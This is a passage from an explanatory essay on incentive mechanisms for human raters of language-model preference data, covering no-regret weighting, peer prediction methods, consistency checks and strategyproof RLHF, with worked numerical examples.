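The proof tracks the sum of all the weights. In each round, this sum shrinks roughly in proportion to the raters' weighted average error. But it can't fall below the best rater's weight, which shrinks only because of that rater's errors. The weighted average error therefore can't exceed the best rater's error by much for long. Averaging the reports before measuring the error can only reduce it.

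Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round approaches zero. Equal weights don't guarantee this, because one rater may be right every time while the others keep pulling the average away from the correct answer.

However, the guarantee is weak over realistic periods. With five raters and 100 rounds, it limits regret to 0.27 per round, but a developer who ignored the raters and always predicted 0.5 would have an error of only 0.25. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years at one round a week. Actual regret may be much lower, since the limit covers the worst case.

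Hao and Duan also ran a simulation with comparisons of Reddit post summaries. With five raters and 100 rounds of 50 comparisons, the weights came to reflect the raters' accuracy. With 100 raters, regret per round under these weights fell towards zero as the number of rounds increased, but it stayed well above zero when the reports were averaged equally or the median report was used. The simulation confirms that the weights track accuracy, but it doesn't show that people would answer honestly, because Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the true outcomes at random.

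### What the mechanism assumes

The mechanism needs an outcome for every comparison, but customers usually see only one answer to a prompt. A developer who knew customers' choices on every pair could train on those choices directly, although raters' reports would be available sooner. The label inferred by Dawid–Skene can't replace the outcome, because the reports help determine that label, and raters scored against it would do best by predicting what the crowd will say.

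Hao and Duan also assume that raters expect the outcome to follow their own preferences. Suppose a rater is 90% likely to prefer a short answer but expects only 30% of customers to agree. Reporting 0.9 gives an expected squared error of 0.57, while reporting 0.3 gives 0.21, so the rater should report their forecast of customers' choices instead of their own preference. A developer may want such forecasts, but they don't show what a minority of raters wants.

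The third assumption is that raters care about the size of their own weight, even though their influence depends on their share of all raters' weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that doubling everyone's weight shouldn't make anyone better off. They show that the same kind of update can give raters a reason to misreport if they want to maximize their expected share in the next round.

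In their example, one rater believes that both outcomes are equally likely, and everyone else reports 0. If the outcome is 1, the others lose a lot of weight, so accuracy adds more to the first rater's share than it would if the outcome were 0. The first rater therefore gains by reporting slightly more than 0.5. With five raters and α = 0.12, the best report is about 0.52, so the distortion is small. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) cites a more general result for a closely related update, which is that the distance by which a rater can usefully misreport shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

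Freeman and colleagues remove the distortion by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own error − weighted average error)),

where η plays the same role as α. The shares always add up to one, so they need no rescaling. A rater's next share falls in a straight line as their own squared error rises, which makes the true belief the best report again. Regret is at most 2√(T ln N), but the proof of truthfulness covers only raters who look one round ahead.

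Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first exactly truthful rule for raters who plan beyond the next round that also drives regret per round toward zero. For each past round, the rule picks one rater at random and gives them a penalty point with a probability between 50% and 75%, depending on their error. It then follows the rater with the fewest points.

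Regret grows roughly with √(TN) under this rule, compared with √(T ln N) under the simpler ones. With 100 raters, that is nearly five times as much regret, ignoring constants. The rule still needs an observed outcome in every round.

### Why agreement alone is a poor reward

Without outcomes to check reports against, the simplest approach is to reward raters for agreeing. But if everyone always chooses the first output, they agree every time without reading anything, and no rater can gain by changing behavior alone, which economists call an equilibrium. Two honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of comparisons, so they would be rewarded more often if both always chose the first output. Even when everyone else is honest, a rater who expects to be in the minority gains by reporting the majority view instead.

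Peer prediction methods try to solve this problem by comparing raters' reports in other ways. The reward can be money, or weight if raters value influence.

One early method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than raters predicted. Suppose 30% of raters prefer a shorter output but the average prediction was 20%. Raters who prefer the shorter output score log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.41, while those who prefer the longer one score log(0.7/0.8) ≈ −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Honest answers can score higher because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do.

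This method can reward a minority view, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the method's guarantee requires a very large number of raters on each item, whereas MultiPref has four. A later version works with small groups, but raters can then earn the most by all giving the same answer.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask raters only for their answers. They pay a rater for agreeing with a peer on a shared comparison, then subtract the agreement expected by chance. They estimate chance agreement from the two raters' answers to comparisons the raters did not share. In the simplest version, they take one such answer from each rater and subtract 1 from the payment if the two match.

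Suppose a developer always shows a newer model's output first, and that output is better in 70% of comparisons. Two raters are each right 80% of the time. When both are honest, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of shared comparisons. Each chooses the first output 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time, so their answers to unrelated comparisons match 0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 53% of the time. The average payment is the difference between these two agreement rates, 0.15.

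| What the two raters do | Agreement | Chance agreement | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| One always chooses the first output, the other is honest | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Both always choose the first output | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One reverses every answer, the other is honest | 0.32 | 0.47 | −0.15 |
| Both reverse every answer | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Both choose the longer output, which comes first half the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

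Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The developer can raise the payments enough to compensate raters for their effort. Raters would earn just as much if they all reversed every answer, but even a small chance of being paired with a trusted, honest rater makes honesty essentially the only equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that a rater who makes no effort answers independently of the content, so it does not cover the last row of the table. Raters can easily see a response's length without reading it, so those who all choose by length can earn more than three times as much as honest raters.

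The proof also assumes a one-coin Dawid–Skene model in which no rater does worse than guessing. If both answers are equally common, the average payment is b₁b₂/2, half the correlation from the three-rater formula. The method therefore pays for the same pattern of agreement that Dawid–Skene uses to estimate accuracy.

### Determinant-based mutual information

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, doesn't assume a right answer. For comparisons with two possible answers, two raters need at least four comparisons in common, which the developer divides into two halves. For each half, the developer calculates

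D = N_AA × N_BB − N_AB × N_BA,

where N_AB is the number of comparisons on which the first rater chose A and the second chose B. The payment is D from the first half multiplied by D from the second.

If the first rater always chooses A, N_BA and N_BB are both zero, so the payment is zero. Raters with opposite tastes tend to have a negative D in each half, so they still earn a positive payment on average. The average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the table of joint answer probabilities, which is why the method is called determinant-based mutual information.

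Distorting answers never raises a rater's expected payment, whatever the other raters do, because it multiplies the determinant by the determinant of the distortion. The absolute value of that factor is 1 if the rater is honest or reverses every answer, and below 1 otherwise. For example, reversing a random 10% of answers multiplies the determinant by 0.8 and the expected payment by 0.8² = 0.64. The payment may still not make effort worthwhile, and *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) describes a later measure designed partly to give raters stronger reasons to make an effort.

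Kong's honesty theorem requires comparisons that look alike in advance and have independent answers. It also assumes that each rater uses the same strategy on every comparison, so it doesn't cover a rater who is honest on most comparisons but lies about one topic.

A second theorem shows that the payments can measure raters' quality if at least three raters are informative. Like Dawid–Skene, this theorem does assume that each comparison has a true label and that raters' answers are independent given that label. With two possible answers, Kong's measure of quality equals the spammer score multiplied by a constant that depends on how common each label is. Honest reporting earns more on average with as few as four comparisons, but ranking raters reliably takes many more.

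### True opinions or shared ones?

In the earlier example of seven raters against three, with 40% of comparisons contested, these methods pay the smaller group less. If the developer compares each rater with a randomly chosen peer under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest rater in the larger group earns 0.23 per comparison on average, while one in the smaller group earns 0.12.

A rater in the smaller group who instead reports the larger group's view, with the same 10% slip rate, earns 0.26. Under Kong's rule, the same switch roughly triples the payment. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium in this example. Kong's theorem still holds because it covers only strategies that start from a rater's own answer, and this rater also uses knowledge of what others prefer.

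The payments therefore reward opinions that help predict other people's reports. The smaller group earns something because its members agree with each other, but a rater whose taste is unrelated to anyone else's earns nothing on average.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* that many earlier guarantees can fail when raters know more than the developer asks them to report. Their method asks each rater to rank several items and pays for each pair that a random peer puts in the same order. The method is truthful if, given everything a rater knows, a peer is more likely to share their ordering of any pair than to reverse it. This condition holds when all raters perceive the same underlying qualities with different amounts of noise. It fails for a rater in the minority who knows that most peers would order some pairs the other way.

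Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, score each comparison using peers' comparisons of overlapping pairs. A rater who prefers A to B gets a bonus if one peer prefers a third item, C, to B, and a penalty if another peer prefers C to A. If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. The method is truthful under the Bradley–Terry model and several related ones, but it needs each item to appear in several comparisons, which outputs in language-model preference data rarely do.

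They tested the payments on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% of people would have earned a positive payment with their real answers, compared with about half with random ones. They had limited the sample to women of similar age and background to better fit their assumptions, and they warn that raters may gain by lying when preferences are polarized.

### Paying for care

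A developer can avoid rewarding popular opinions by paying raters for consistency with themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this with checks by an expert. In their model, a rater pays attention to a share η of comparisons and guesses on the rest. The two checks give

chance of agreeing with the expert = ½ + cη/2

chance of repeating the same answer = ½ + (1 − δ)η/2,

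where c is high when both people have clear and similar preferences, and δ measures how inconsistent the rater is even when paying attention. The check with the larger multiplier on η reveals more about attention per comparison.

Expert checks take a lot of work when preferences are close. On three of four preference datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons per rater to keep errors reasonably low. If a rater labels 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to redo a large share of them. Repeated comparisons needed fewer checks across a wide range of settings.

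That advantage depends on values of δ that the researchers assumed. In the study of personalised answers described earlier, people repeated their choice 68% of the time, which makes (1 − δ)η equal to 0.36. In the summary project, raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, which makes cη equal to 0.44. These figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that expert checks can sometimes reveal more than consistency checks. The model also assumes that careless raters guess, but a rater who always picks the longer output would pass a consistency check without reading either one.

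Liu and colleagues then compare two ways a company could base pay on the results. One is a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, and the other is pay that rises steadily with the number of consistent answers. They measure how far each falls short of an ideal arrangement in which the company can see the rater's effort. With n checks, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for steadily rising pay, and no other payment scheme can improve on the 1/n rate. Increasing the checks from 100 to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay.

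This approach doesn't penalize a careful rater for an unusual preference. But it assumes that raters care only about money and effort, as the peer-prediction methods above generally do. A rater who wants to change the model's behaviour may accept lower pay to do so.

### Raters who care about the trained model

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want the trained model to suit their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

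A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. In the worst case, any strategyproof method for k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, even with unlimited data. The proof treats raters as voters and possible model behaviours as candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed candidates. Following one rater is very bad if everyone else wants the opposite, and both fixed candidates may be bad for everyone.

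Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method fits a separate reward to each rater and takes the median of the raters' values for each feature. It accounts for uncertainty in these estimates by choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case score.

A median is hard to manipulate. If three raters want answers of 100, 200 and 600 words, the average is 300, and the third rater can raise it to 600 by asking for 1,500. The median stays at 200 however much the third rater exaggerates. A weighted median would also be hard to manipulate if the developer fixed the weights in advance, but not if the weights depended on the same reports.

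Hao and Duan found that using the median does not make honest reporting the best strategy in their setting, because raters gain weight when their own report is the median and so all try to report the same number. The raters in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, by contrast, care only about how the trained model behaves.

Estimation errors still leave some room for manipulation. If each rater judges n comparisons and the reward depends on d features, the most that a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The trained model's shortfall from the best average benefit is at most about

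√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible behaviours. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it falls as the number of raters grows. The second comes from estimating each rater's reward separately. Doubling the number of raters means that each must judge four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The factor of k remains in the guarantee even when all raters want the same thing.

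Current preference datasets are too small for this guarantee to help. MultiPref has about 184 labels per rater, while Llama-3-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If the reward used all of them as features, √(d/n) would be √(4,096/184), or about 4.7, and the guarantee multiplies this by the number of raters. The method would need far fewer features or far more labels per rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested neither, as their results are entirely theoretical.
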